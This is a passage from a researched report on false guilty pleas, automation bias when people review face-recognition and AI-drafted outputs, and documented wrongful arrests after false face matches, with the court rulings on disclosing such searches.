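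Very early offers are especially risky because weak cases haven't yet been dropped. In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, prosecutors send many cases to special courts soon after arrest. Wilford and colleagues report that the defence typically gets a police report, the client's criminal record and an offer that expires before prosecutors have to share their evidence. Under the standard wording, any later offer will be "substantially harsher." Between 2019 and 2021, prosecutors in the county fully pursued only 36.7% of the cases referred to them, so a defendant who pleads guilty in the first weeks may be convicted in a case that would later have been dropped.

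### Why a pooled rate of 25% means little

Pokorny's dissertation also reports a pooled false guilty plea rate of 25.4%, with a confidence interval from 15.3% to 39.1%, which Pokorny interprets as about a quarter of defendants in the studied populations. But the dissertation's summary does not explain which denominator the underlying percentages use, and plea research uses several.

In the 2021 simulation, for example, 13.7% of innocent participants pleaded guilty. The same data imply that 22.2% of guilty pleas are false if half of all defendants are guilty, and 6.7% if 80% are. *Commonalities in false guilty plea cases* (Redlich, Wilford and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 25% of the nearly 3,300 exonerations in the National Registry of Exonerations came from guilty pleas. This figure doesn't show what share of guilty pleas are false.

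An average of such percentages would not measure any one thing. Unless a breakdown shows that the studies measured the same thing, the 25.4% should carry no weight as an estimate of how many real guilty pleas are wrong. The dissertation's detention estimate is more useful because it compares people who were held with people who were not.

### The innocence effect

Pleas might also expose errors by separating innocent defendants from guilty ones. *The Innocence Effect* (Gazal-Ayal and Tor, 2012) argues that innocent people are much more likely to refuse offers that guilty people in the same position would accept. Some are optimistic about their chances at trial, and others can't bring themselves to admit to something they didn't do. Gazal-Ayal and Tor conclude that plea bargaining reduces wrongful convictions, because guilty defendants take most of the deals and innocent ones go to trial,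 where juries acquit some of them.

A study of 466 exonerations found that only 37 people, or 7.9%, had pleaded guilty, compared with about 90% in similar felony cases. Fear of execution explained 14 of the 16 guilty pleas in homicide cases. Of the people who had falsely confessed to police, 34% later pleaded guilty, compared with 3.5% of the others.

People who plead guilty are less likely to be exonerated, so exonerations undercount innocent people who plead guilty. To reduce this bias, Gazal-Ayal and Tor looked separately at 96 exonerations in which someone had identified the real offender, and found that 12.5% of the exonerated defendants had pleaded guilty. Some bias remains, because police and lawyers have less reason to look for another offender after a guilty plea. Guilty pleas' share of all exonerations has roughly tripled since their study, from 7.9% to about 25%, probably in part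 because of bulk re-checks like the one in Harris County.

Their best evidence comes from Tulia, a small Texas town where an undercover officer framed 38 people for selling drugs. The first eight to face trial all refused to plead guilty. One of them, Fred Brookins, had already seen juries convict five others on the same officer's testimony. He turned down a five-year offer against his lawyer's advice and received 20 years. Sentences for the eight ranged from 20 to 434 years.

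After that, only three of the remaining 30 went to trial. The other 27 pleaded guilty, many in return for sentences without prison. Gazal-Ayal and Tor stress that 29% of the Tulia defendants went to trial, while only 0.5% of defendants in Texas drug cases chose a jury. The difference is large, but 71% of a group of innocent people still pleaded guilty. The drop from eight refusals out of eight to three out of 30 also suggests that the innocence effect can largely disappear once people see how harshly those who refuse are sentenced. Plea offers had improved too, so the harsh sentences may not explain the whole drop.

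The experiments support the basic claim, since guilty participants accepted plea offers more often than innocent ones in every experiment, but the size of the difference varies. It is very large when students imagine a robbery charge, and much smaller when they face a real accusation and expect to lose. Dervan and Edkins compare their results with data that the law professor Russell Covey collected on two police scandals, one of them Tulia. Among people whose convictions came under review, 77% of the innocent had pleaded guilty, compared with 88% of those who were not innocent. The second group was therefore only 1.14 times as likely to have pleaded guilty, although the numbers are small and leave out anyone a jury acquitted.

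Refusing a plea only gives a lawyer, a prosecutor or a jury another chance to find an error, and in Tulia the first eight defendants all lost. Defendants who refuse and lose get a longer sentence than the plea offered, which Gazal-Ayal and Tor call the "cost of innocence". Their argument is most convincing for serious charges, where defendants have a lot to lose by pleading guilty and a lawyer may have time to investigate. It is much weaker for a minor theft, where a plea might mean going home the same day.

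### What the experiments leave out

Nobody in these experiments could go to prison, which is probably a bigger weakness than the use of students. Gazal-Ayal and Tor cite earlier research in which students and prisoners gave roughly similar answers to questions about plea bargaining, and the 2021 simulation included hundreds of people from outside universities.

Students in a hypothetical case can refuse a plea deal on principle without consequences. Luna and Redlich's students faced an expected sentence of about 6.5 to 11 years at trial (65% of 10 to 17 years) and could have pleaded guilty in exchange for two to five years, but 96% of the innocent ones refused. One wrote, "I'm very confident that my innocence will be proven." Some defendants feel the same way, but they risk prison if they are wrong.

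Real defendants plead guilty more often than most of these participants did. In the 2021 simulation, fewer than half of the guilty participants accepted a plea offer, whereas almost everyone sentenced in federal court has pleaded guilty. The comparison is loose, partly because real defendants may receive several offers, but it suggests that the simulation applied much less pressure than the courts do.

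Innocent people might, however resist a real charge more strongly than students resisted an accusation of cheating. Someone who is convicted can lose their job or, if they aren't a citizen, the right to stay in the country, and students who admitted to cheating faced nothing comparable. Participants also knew their exact chance of conviction and whether they were innocent, which some of the Harris County defendants probably didn't know.

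Nijeer Parks, arrested in New Jersey after a false face match, considered pleading guilty even though he knew he was innocent. Researchers can't ethically jail innocent people and offer to release them if they confess, so they can't measure how many would accept the kind of deal Andre took.

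## Experiments on people who review machine output

Agencies usually promise that a person reviews the machine's results, which is meant to stop a false match or a wrong fraud flag before it leads to a plea offer or a penalty notice. Such review has a poor record in Michigan, where the unemployment agency reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff. But case files rarely show whether staff checked carefully and still got it wrong, or barely checked at all. Experiments can measure how many wrong outputs reviewers accept and how well people do the same task without the machine.

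The main concern is automation bias, which can lead people to accept wrong output and to overlook problems the software didn't flag. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

### Confirming a face match

Comparing photos of strangers is harder than most people expect. Even with good images, the average person gets 20% to 30% of standard test pairs wrong, and professionals who compare faces every day are often no better.

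Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 members of the public 78 pairs of faces, each for two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the photos showed the same person, then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. It was wrong on six pairs, taken from those that had been hardest for a real algorithm to classify.

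Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% of the time with the system's help, but they would have scored 92.3% by accepting every answer the system gave. The table shows where the differences arose. The figures for people are approximate, calculated from the averages and counts in the article.

| | Correct on the 72 pairs the system got right | Correct on the 6 pairs it got wrong |
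| --- | --- | --- |
| System alone | 72 | 0 |
| People alone | 48.2 | 2.7 |
| People who saw the system's answer | 59.9 | 1.6 |

People accepted about 73% of the system's errors, but would have got only 55% of those pairs wrong by themselves. Their willingness to switch to the system's answer depended only weakly on whether it was correct. They gave up a right answer about 40% of the time when the system disagreed, and a wrong answer about half the time when the system was right.

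Participants rejected about seven correct answers for every system error they caught, which is a serious objection to human review if the aim is overall accuracy. In a police search, though, rejecting a true match means losing a lead, while accepting a false one can put an innocent person in jail. A reviewer who caught 27% of false matches would still be worth having, but would miss most of them. The 27% figure combines false matches with missed matches, and real officers can study the photos for longer than ten seconds.

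Warnings about accuracy may not help much. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three experiments with 94, 78 and 75 people, using suggestions that were right roughly 93% of the time. In one, they labelled the same algorithm as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. The label did not significantly change how well people handled wrong suggestions, although only 14 of the 192 pairs had one. People did worse with a wrong suggestion than with no suggestion.

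In earlier experiments, reported in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022), participants also often failed to correct the system, even though it made mistakes only on face pairs that people working alone got right more than 89% of the time. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, however, people who trusted the system more were more accurate with its help, as one would expect when most of its answers are right.

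### Choosing among look-alikes

These experiments used one pair of faces at a time, but police usually search a whole database and get a list of candidates. The larger the database, the more likely it is to contain an innocent person who looks very much like the culprit, and the software puts such people at the top of the list. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks similar enough to fool a reviewer. A database of 10,000 innocent people has about a 10% chance of including one, while a database of a million would contain about ten.

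Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, gave 149 members of the public two lists of candidates from simulated searches. Each list came with a real surveillance image of a suspect and showed three presumably innocent people whom the researchers had found by reverse image search. Each face on one list had a randomly assigned "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84, and each face on the other had a randomly assigned piece of personal history, such as convictions for similar crimes or service in the Coast Guard.

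On the list with scores, 74% of participants picked one of the innocent candidates as the culprit. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, but didn't choose it significantly more often than the others. Personal history had a stronger effect. Of the people who picked someone from the list with personal histories, 51% chose the man with similar convictions, more than twice the share who chose the Coast Guard veteran.

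No group saw the faces without extra information, so the experiment can't show whether the scores made people more likely to pick someone. The candidate list may be the larger problem. In a pilot test, students gave even the most similar candidate an average similarity rating below four out of seven, yet three quarters of participants thought they had found the culprit. But on the list with personal histories, 44% of participants correctly rejected all three candidates. The suspects were white on one list and Black on the other, so race might explain some of the difference in results.

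Even experienced professional facial examiners have made errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, with images better than those from most shop cameras. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) describes a study in which passport staff compared each applicant with the eight most similar faces in a database. The algorithm could reliably find the right person among more than a million photos, but the staff's choices limited its success.

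### Professionals and officials with algorithmic advice

Some of the worst results come from experts doing their own jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These drops are measured against correct advice, so they overstate the harm relative to no advice.

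Other studies have found much less deference. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. In five of the nine, paid online workers did unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether someone would reoffend. All four studies without evidence of the bias used experts on realistic tasks. This suggests that some laboratory results reflect low effort by people with nothing at stake, but the radiologists show that expertise alone doesn't prevent the bias.

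People may also defer more readily to advice that matches a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants followed it no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in a second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

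Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a similar problem in 2019, when online participants used a risk tool to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial. The tool's advice raised their risk predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. If officials behave the same way, they will catch fewer errors about people they already suspect, and an average detection rate won't show the difference.

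Machine advice can also help people find mistakes. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a language model that looks for defects in the paperwork when a defendant hasn't responded to a lawsuit. In a study with 66 law students, those who used it were 5.6% more accurate and 25.9% faster at checking each requirement. The program quoted the passages behind its conclusions, so students could check its advice against the documents. Court staff have less time than the students did, so they may benefit more, or check the quotations less carefully. Someone reviewing a face match sees only the two faces and has no comparable passage to check.

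### Checking AI-written text

A false sentence in a report can read like a true one, so a reviewer needs something to compare it with. Clinicians who check notes of their own conversations can draw on memory or a recording. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, human checks reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Missing information is harder to spot than a wrong word, because nothing on the page shows that it is missing.

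Police supervisors usually review reports of events they didn't witness. Adams and colleagues asked 92 supervisors, who had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years, to evaluate 80 police reports, some written with AI. The supervisors didn't know which reports these were and guessed no better than chance. They wanted changes to most reports and rated the AI-assisted ones as less accurate on average, but they approved both kinds about 22% of the time. The experiment didn't plant errors in the reports, so it can't measure how often supervisors catch them.

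Even people who know what happened can't fully rely on memory to catch errors in a report. *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 432 people received an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, read an AI-generated report that was either accurate or contained false details. The false details impaired participants' memory of the incident, so an officer who reads a draft report and then checks it against memory may already be remembering the draft's version of events.

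### Why wrong outputs get through

One mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from the suggestion and adjust too little. Fysh and Bindemann found that labels from a supposed algorithm affected people's judgments even when the researchers told them to ignore the labels. People are more influenced by the suggestion when they are unsure. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been definite.

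Time pressure may add to this. Participants changed their answers more often when they had two seconds with the photos than when they had ten. Wrong advice from the system reduced the number of correct answers by 44% in the two-second condition and 31% in the ten-second one. That difference was not statistically significant, but each condition had only two wrong suggestions, too few for a reliable test.

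If 95 of every 100 suggested matches are correct, a reviewer who approves them all is right 95% of the time but catches none of the errors. When Kokje and colleagues reduced the share of pairs showing different people from 50% to 10% or 5%, overall accuracy didn't change significantly, but people became more inclined to answer "match". This tendency is reasonable in a border queue, since most travellers carry their own passport, but it is much more dangerous when a search returns people who merely resemble a culprit.

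Like police who use roadside drug tests, reviewers seldom learn about the errors they let through. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health workers, found that they checked about 70% of AI-drafted text on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had already come across errors checked more. A survey can't prove what caused these differences, but they fit Fysh and Bindemann's finding that people relied more on an algorithm, and missed more of its errors, after a run of correct answers with feedback.

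### When a second reviewer knows the first result

A second reviewer adds much less protection if they already know what the first one decided. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after researchers led them to believe the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study, DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently if they knew one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. A false guilty plea could therefore help produce the forensic evidence that seems to confirm it.

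Computer rankings can have the same effect. Itiel Dror and colleagues ran real searches of a fingerprint database but shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

Suppose two reviewers would each miss 40% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated. If they work separately, both will miss only 16%. If the second reviewer sees the first result and simply goes along with it half the time, 28% get through:

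0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.28

If the second reviewer always goes along with the first, 40% of errors get through, but the file still shows that two people approved the match.

Even a second reviewer who doesn't know the first result will often make the same mistake. A Notre Dame researcher, quoted in the Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, says that people and AI usually judge similarity between faces in the same way. People who are good at recognizing faces agree with the AI at least 15% more often than others do. They may be better reviewers overall, but they could make the same mistake as the algorithm when two different people look very alike.

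### What improves detection

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Kokje and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that this makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but say it hasn't significantly improved overall accuracy in early face-matching studies. Participants in Hua's study decided first and still abandoned about 40% of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Recording both decisions at least shows afterwards who changed their mind.

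It may be better to combine the person's and the algorithm's judgments with a formula, so that the person never sees the algorithm's answer. Earlier face-matching research found that this could be more accurate than either the person or the algorithm alone, and in one study it was almost perfectly accurate. This method is difficult to use in a police search, where the reviewer sees a face only because the algorithm selected it.

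*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people liked it less than easier designs, so a busy agency might be tempted to turn it off. Requiring a written reason for each approval is a similar idea, but none of the experiments described here tested it, and a reviewer could comply by writing "faces look similar" every time.

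More information helps reviewers only if it can expose the error. Kokje and colleagues added similarity percentages to the system's answers, which made people more certain but no better at rejecting wrong answers. Body-camera footage gives people an independent record to check a report against. Spearing and colleagues found that watching the footage and actively looking for errors were "largely effective" at reducing the harm from a false report, although their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, describes the protection as partial.

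Agencies could measure how well their reviewers catch errors by secretly planting some in the normal flow of cases. Stewart and Kukucka propose adding faces of people who can't be guilty, such as someone who died before the crime, to the list reviewers choose from. Without such faces, a reviewer can pick the wrong person and nobody will immediately know. Their experiment did not test the proposal, but similar tests are possible in other fields. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had education experts review student work with deliberately inaccurate scores.

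Suppose a police force plants 200 false matches over a year and its reviewers catch 50. The catch rate is 25%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the reviewers also caught ten genuine false matches that year, about 40 probably reached them and 30 got through:

errors that reached the reviewers = errors caught ÷ catch rate = 10 ÷ 0.25 = 40

If the planted faces look less like the culprit than the candidates from a real search do, reviewers will reject more of them, and the force will underestimate how many innocent people its reviewers have approved as matches.

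## Face recognition arrests and undisclosed searches

Outside the laboratory, a false face match usually becomes known only after police arrest someone who can show they were somewhere else.

A search begins with a picture of the unknown culprit, called the probe image. The software converts the face into numbers, compares it with the faces in a database and ranks those faces by similarity. This candidate list can contain hundreds of faces, according to Clare Garvie's 2023 article in the magazine of the NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is the wrong person. As the database grows, the wrong candidates also look more like the person in the probe image. Florida's police could search more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit by Robert Dillon, whom police arrested after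 a false match. The score beside each face measures only similarity, so a "93% match" doesn't mean there is a 93% chance that police have the right person.

### How the errors came to light

The table compares five American cases. Dillon, Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio have lawsuits in progress, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations against the police.

| Person | Accusation | Evidence against the match | Who raised it | From arrest to the end of the case |
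| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angela Lipps | Bank fraud in North Dakota | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | Her lawyer | July to December 2025 |
| Kimberlee Williams | Bank fraud in Maryland | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland | Williams, in three counties | June to December 2021 |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Cheque fraud in Kentucky | Proof that he was not at the bank | Osorio | 2024 to 2025 |
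| Robert Dillon | Trying to lure a child in northern Florida | He lived more than 300 miles away | Dillon, by phone, eight months before his arrest (alleged) | Weeks, in 2024 |
| Nijeer Parks | Several charges after a suspect fled a New Jersey hotel | An alibi miles from the scene | A judge, who asked for more than the match | Nearly a year from February 2019 |

US Marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint while she was babysitting. Facial recognition had mistakenly identified her as a woman Fargo police wanted for using a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Her lawyer eventually asked for her bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of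 the fraud. By the time she got home, she had lost her house, car and dog.

Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, replied that his department doesn't "possess" face recognition, although it can draw on federal systems. He said prosecutors had found probable cause for the charges. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* also quotes him as saying "the system isn't perfect". Prosecutors can still bring the charges again if they find more evidence.

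Lipps alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and didn't look like the woman in the footage. She also alleges that the face recognition search used the photo on the fake ID, not a picture from the bank's cameras, and that the detective failed to disclose this. If so, even a correct match would have been weak evidence, because the photo on a forged ID might not show the person carrying it.

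In Kimberlee Williams's case, police didn't know who had run the search. A bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to Crimedex, a national mailing list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with Williams's name. Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, report that the investigator told police in Montgomery County that the name came from "facial recognition software". Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" Williams as a suspect in the Montgomery case, which made the match look like an identification by a person, backed by another police force.

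Security staff at an Oklahoma military base found the warrants when Williams accompanied her daughter on a food delivery. Williams spent six months in jail. Montgomery County's prosecutors dropped their charges in October 2021, but those in the two neighbouring counties took until December, according to the ACLU of Maryland, even though all three cases rested on the same search.

The ACLU of Maryland alleges that the Montgomery detective hid the search from the magistrate, writing only that someone had "identified" Williams and that the detective had confirmed it by comparing photos. In 2024 a Montgomery police captain, Nicholas Picerno, said of the department's practice that "we're not making arrests based solely on facial recognition leads". Officers could have said the same of Williams's arrest if a detective's comparison of two similar faces counts as further evidence.

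Osorio's case began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash a fake cheque in Florence, Kentucky. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026) describes a search that returned both Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man, who had a Facebook profile under another name. Osorio's lawsuit gives no reason why the detective, Ryan Kilmer, chose him. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

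Parks spent ten days in jail. Criminal Legal News reports that his lawyer asked at the first hearing how police had identified him, and that the court then demanded more evidence before the case could proceed. According to Yu and Wessler, police in Woodbridge had not waited for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

In at least three of these cases, the accused person or their lawyer had to find the evidence that disproved the match. In Parks's case, the error came to light only after his lawyer asked a question and a judge acted on it. Police do not seem to have found any of the errors by rechecking the search.

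Similar cases have occurred outside the US. Police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a search matched him to a suspect in a Milton Keynes burglary, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest in UK*. Police had kept an earlier mugshot of him. When police search only mugshots, a false match can only identify someone they have photographed before, and that person's record may make the match look more convincing.

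### The people missing from the list

In spring 2026, Yu and Wessler listed 14 known wrongful arrests in the US. By July, the ACLU had counted 15, having added Jalil Richardson, whom Jacksonville police had brought from North Carolina over a car theft. Neither list includes Osorio or a 38-year-old father called "Nick", whose arrest in the Jacksonville area Payne (2026) describes in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. Including these two, there are at least 17 known wrongful arrests.

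At least ten of the 17 had unusually good evidence that police had the wrong person. Six lived in another state or hundreds of miles from the crime: Lipps, Kimberlee Williams, Osorio, Dillon, Richardson and Randal Quran Reid, whom police arrested in Georgia on a Louisiana warrant. Parks had an alibi. Three others were visibly different from the culprit. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

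The number of distant victims doesn't prove that local ones are going unnoticed, because when police search a national database, most look-alikes will live far away, as most people do. But distance also makes an error much easier to prove. Suppose police wrongly arrest 200 people who live far away and 800 who live nearby. If 30% of the distant group and 2% of the local group clear their names publicly, the known cases will consist of 60 distant people and 16 local ones. Distant people would then make up 79% of the known cases but only 20% of all the wrongful arrests. These figures are invented, but a bias toward distant victims is hard to avoid.

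Richardson was clocked in at work hundreds of miles away at the time of the theft, according to Futurism. Even so, two supposed eyewitness accounts helped establish probable cause, and he spent nearly three months in jail, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Someone who was home alone a mile from the crime would have no time card to show where they were, and if the charge were shoplifting, they would have much less reason to keep fighting it.

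Francisco Arteaga had a weaker alibi. New Jersey police charged him with a 2019 armed robbery after New York police matched him to footage from the shop. He said that he had been visiting relatives in New York and that a friend of his aunt's had seen him there, but the friend died of COVID-19 before confirming it. Arteaga eventually pleaded guilty. He may have committed the robbery, but if he didn't, his innocence will now be extremely difficult to prove.

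Willie Lynch's conviction is uncertain in the same way. In 2015 Jacksonville detectives used the Florida system to identify the man who had sold them $50 worth of crack cocaine. The software gave the match only one star for confidence, but an analyst sent officers Lynch's photo and criminal history. Lynch maintains that the match was false. Neither man appears among the known wrongful arrests, and neither does Andre, who took a deal in the sock theft case.

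Known errors also tend to surface late. The ACLU gives both the month of the arrest and the month it became public for 12 of the cases. The median gap was nine and a half months, but the gap was nearly three and a half years for Christopher Gatlin in St. Louis and almost five for Kimberlee Williams. The real median is probably longer, because the list does not yet include recent errors that will take years to surface.

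Clearing someone's record can make errors harder to count. A judge ordered officials to expunge Nick's case, and Dillon needed nearly a year to have his arrest removed. Both had good reason to want this, because someone can lose a job over an arrest record. But once officials erase a case, researchers who later search arrest files can't find it.

### Searches that arrest reports leave out

The 17 known arrests are few compared with how often police use the software. In 2024 the Washington Post obtained records from police in 15 states covering more than 1,000 investigations over four years, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*. The Post found that police had arrested hundreds of people after a search connected them to a crime, and routinely failed to tell them about the search.

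Officers often wrote that they had identified the suspect "through investigative means", or credited a witness or another officer. In Evansville, Indiana, police said they had recognized a man from his tattooed arms, long hair and old booking photos. Police in Pflugerville, Texas, credited "investigative databases". Internal records showed that both departments had used face recognition, but the accused men or their lawyers said nobody had told them about it. Pflugerville declined to comment, and Evansville didn't reply.

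Miami's police used face recognition 2,500 times over four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and over 50 convictions, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Only 7% of the people involved learned of the search. If that percentage refers to arrests, about 173 of the people arrested did not learn of it. Miami's assistant police chief, Armando Aguilar, said the department was changing its policy to require disclosure in every case.

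These records can't provide an error rate, because nobody re-checked the matches. But if 2% of the 1,000 investigations had led police to arrest an innocent person, the Post's sample alone would include about 20 wrongful arrests, more than the known total for the whole country.

Known errors may instead be few because most matches are right and officers usually discard the bad ones. The Miami figures support this a little, with only one arrest for every 13 searches, and the best algorithms have become much more accurate. But a search can also end without an arrest for other reasons, such as the software finding nobody or police being unable to locate the person. Officers are also unlikely to discard the most dangerous false matches, which are the ones that look right.

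Police use the software often enough for a low error rate to matter. By 2016 they were searching the Florida system about 8,000 times a month, according to Garvie. At that pace, if one search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, Florida would have nearly ten a year. Only four arrests on the list of 17 came from Florida police investigations.

### How a witness hides the search

Police often show a witness the face the software found. If the witness confirms the match, the case file contains a witness identification, which officers can cite without mentioning the search.

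Dillon's lawsuit describes this process. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer photographed a computer screen showing the security footage, and the ACLU believes that these photos became the probe image. In December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported a "93% match" with Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away.

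The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. When Dillon called the department afterwards, the person who answered told him that O'Connell's call sounded like a scam. O'Connell allegedly never noted the conversation with Dillon in his file.

In January, another officer showed six photos to the restaurant's manager. She chose Dillon's and wrote that she was 100% sure. She had not seen everything that happened between the man and the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer. O'Connell's warrant application cited the match and the manager's choice. The application allegedly left out that the culprit was a regular, that Dillon lived in Fort Myers and had denied everything, and that licence plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county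 over three days. A judge who knew that the culprit was a regular would probably have asked why Dillon lived 300 miles from the restaurant. The plate results are weak evidence, because plate readers miss some cars and people travel in other ways.

The local police and the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told ABC News that they couldn't comment. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system, blamed the officer who made the case for arrest. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) quotes the office's statement that search results "are never 'matches'" and that it teaches this in training. Dillon sued Pinellas at first, but the amended complaint in July dropped it as a defendant.

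The manager's certainty added little to the evidence because police fill a photo line-up with people who resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect chosen by the software will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any of the others.

The method Wilford and colleagues used for guilty pleas can show how much this matters. Suppose, using invented percentages, that witnesses pick the real culprit 60% of the time. In a fair line-up, they pick a particular innocent suspect 10% of the time, so their choice multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is a close look-alike, they might pick him 40% of the time, and their choice multiplies the odds by only 1.5. For a suspect with a 20% chance of being guilty, being picked raises that chance to 60% in the fair line-up but only 27% in the look-alike one. A judge who doesn't know about the search has no reason to treat the two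 identifications differently.

More than half of the ACLU's 15 cases involved a witness who picked the false match from a photo line-up. Some of these witnesses had not seen the crime. In Arteaga's case, one of the two employees who chose his photo hadn't been in the shop during the robbery. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches after someone who had only watched video of the theft picked him out.

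By the time a case reaches court, the software may no longer appear in the evidence. Criminal Legal News describes cases built around "clean" evidence that police found later, such as a vehicle or a confession, with an undisclosed algorithm as the only link between the crime and the defendant. Calling the match an investigative lead is reasonable if police then test it, but it also lets prosecutors argue that they needn't tell the defence about it because they don't plan to use it at trial.

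### The right to know about a search

Under *Brady v. Maryland*, prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence that could change the outcome. Florida prosecutors hadn't given Lynch the other faces on the candidate list, but in 2018 an appeals court rejected his *Brady* claim because he had not shown a reasonable probability that the documents would have changed the verdict. This test is hard for defendants to meet because they must show how evidence they never had would have affected their trial.

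New Jersey now gives defendants much stronger rights to information about face searches. EPIC (2023), a privacy organization, explains that the state's search found no match in Arteaga's case, so detectives sent the footage to New York police. An appeals court ruled in June 2023 that Arteaga was entitled to 13 kinds of information, including the source code, error rates, any edits to the probe image, the full candidate list and the analyst's qualifications.

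In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed that decision in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Jersey City police were investigating a murder when an informant gave them the Instagram name of a man seen near the shooting. The police ran the man's profile picture through face recognition and got Tybear Miles. Prosecutors argued that the search was irrelevant because they wouldn't use it at trial. They handed over four pages, which seem to come from two searches. One ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, while the other's top five results were all pictures of him. The state police had no record of any request, and the public defender's office said it was very unclear where the results had come from.

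The court unanimously ordered the state to disclose which software and database it had used, and how. The court said this basic information would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases, but it rejected the idea that every defendant should get the same 13 items. A defendant who wants source code or other trade secrets must show a particular need for them. Miles's lawyer admitted that he didn't yet know whether he needed the code.

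This is a sensible compromise. Most defence lawyers lack both the time and the expertise to examine source code, but a candidate list that ranks seven people above the defendant is easy to understand. The court also held that such a list could help show someone else was guilty. That makes it look more like exculpatory evidence than evidence that only discredits a witness, a distinction that matters for guilty pleas.

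A right to information about a search does little for a defendant if nobody can produce the information. After Arteaga won the right to details of the search in his case, prosecutors said they couldn't supply them because the search had taken place in another state. By then he had been in jail for nearly four years. He pleaded guilty and went home to his children, according to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use* (2024). The state public defender's office said in 2024 that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to comply.

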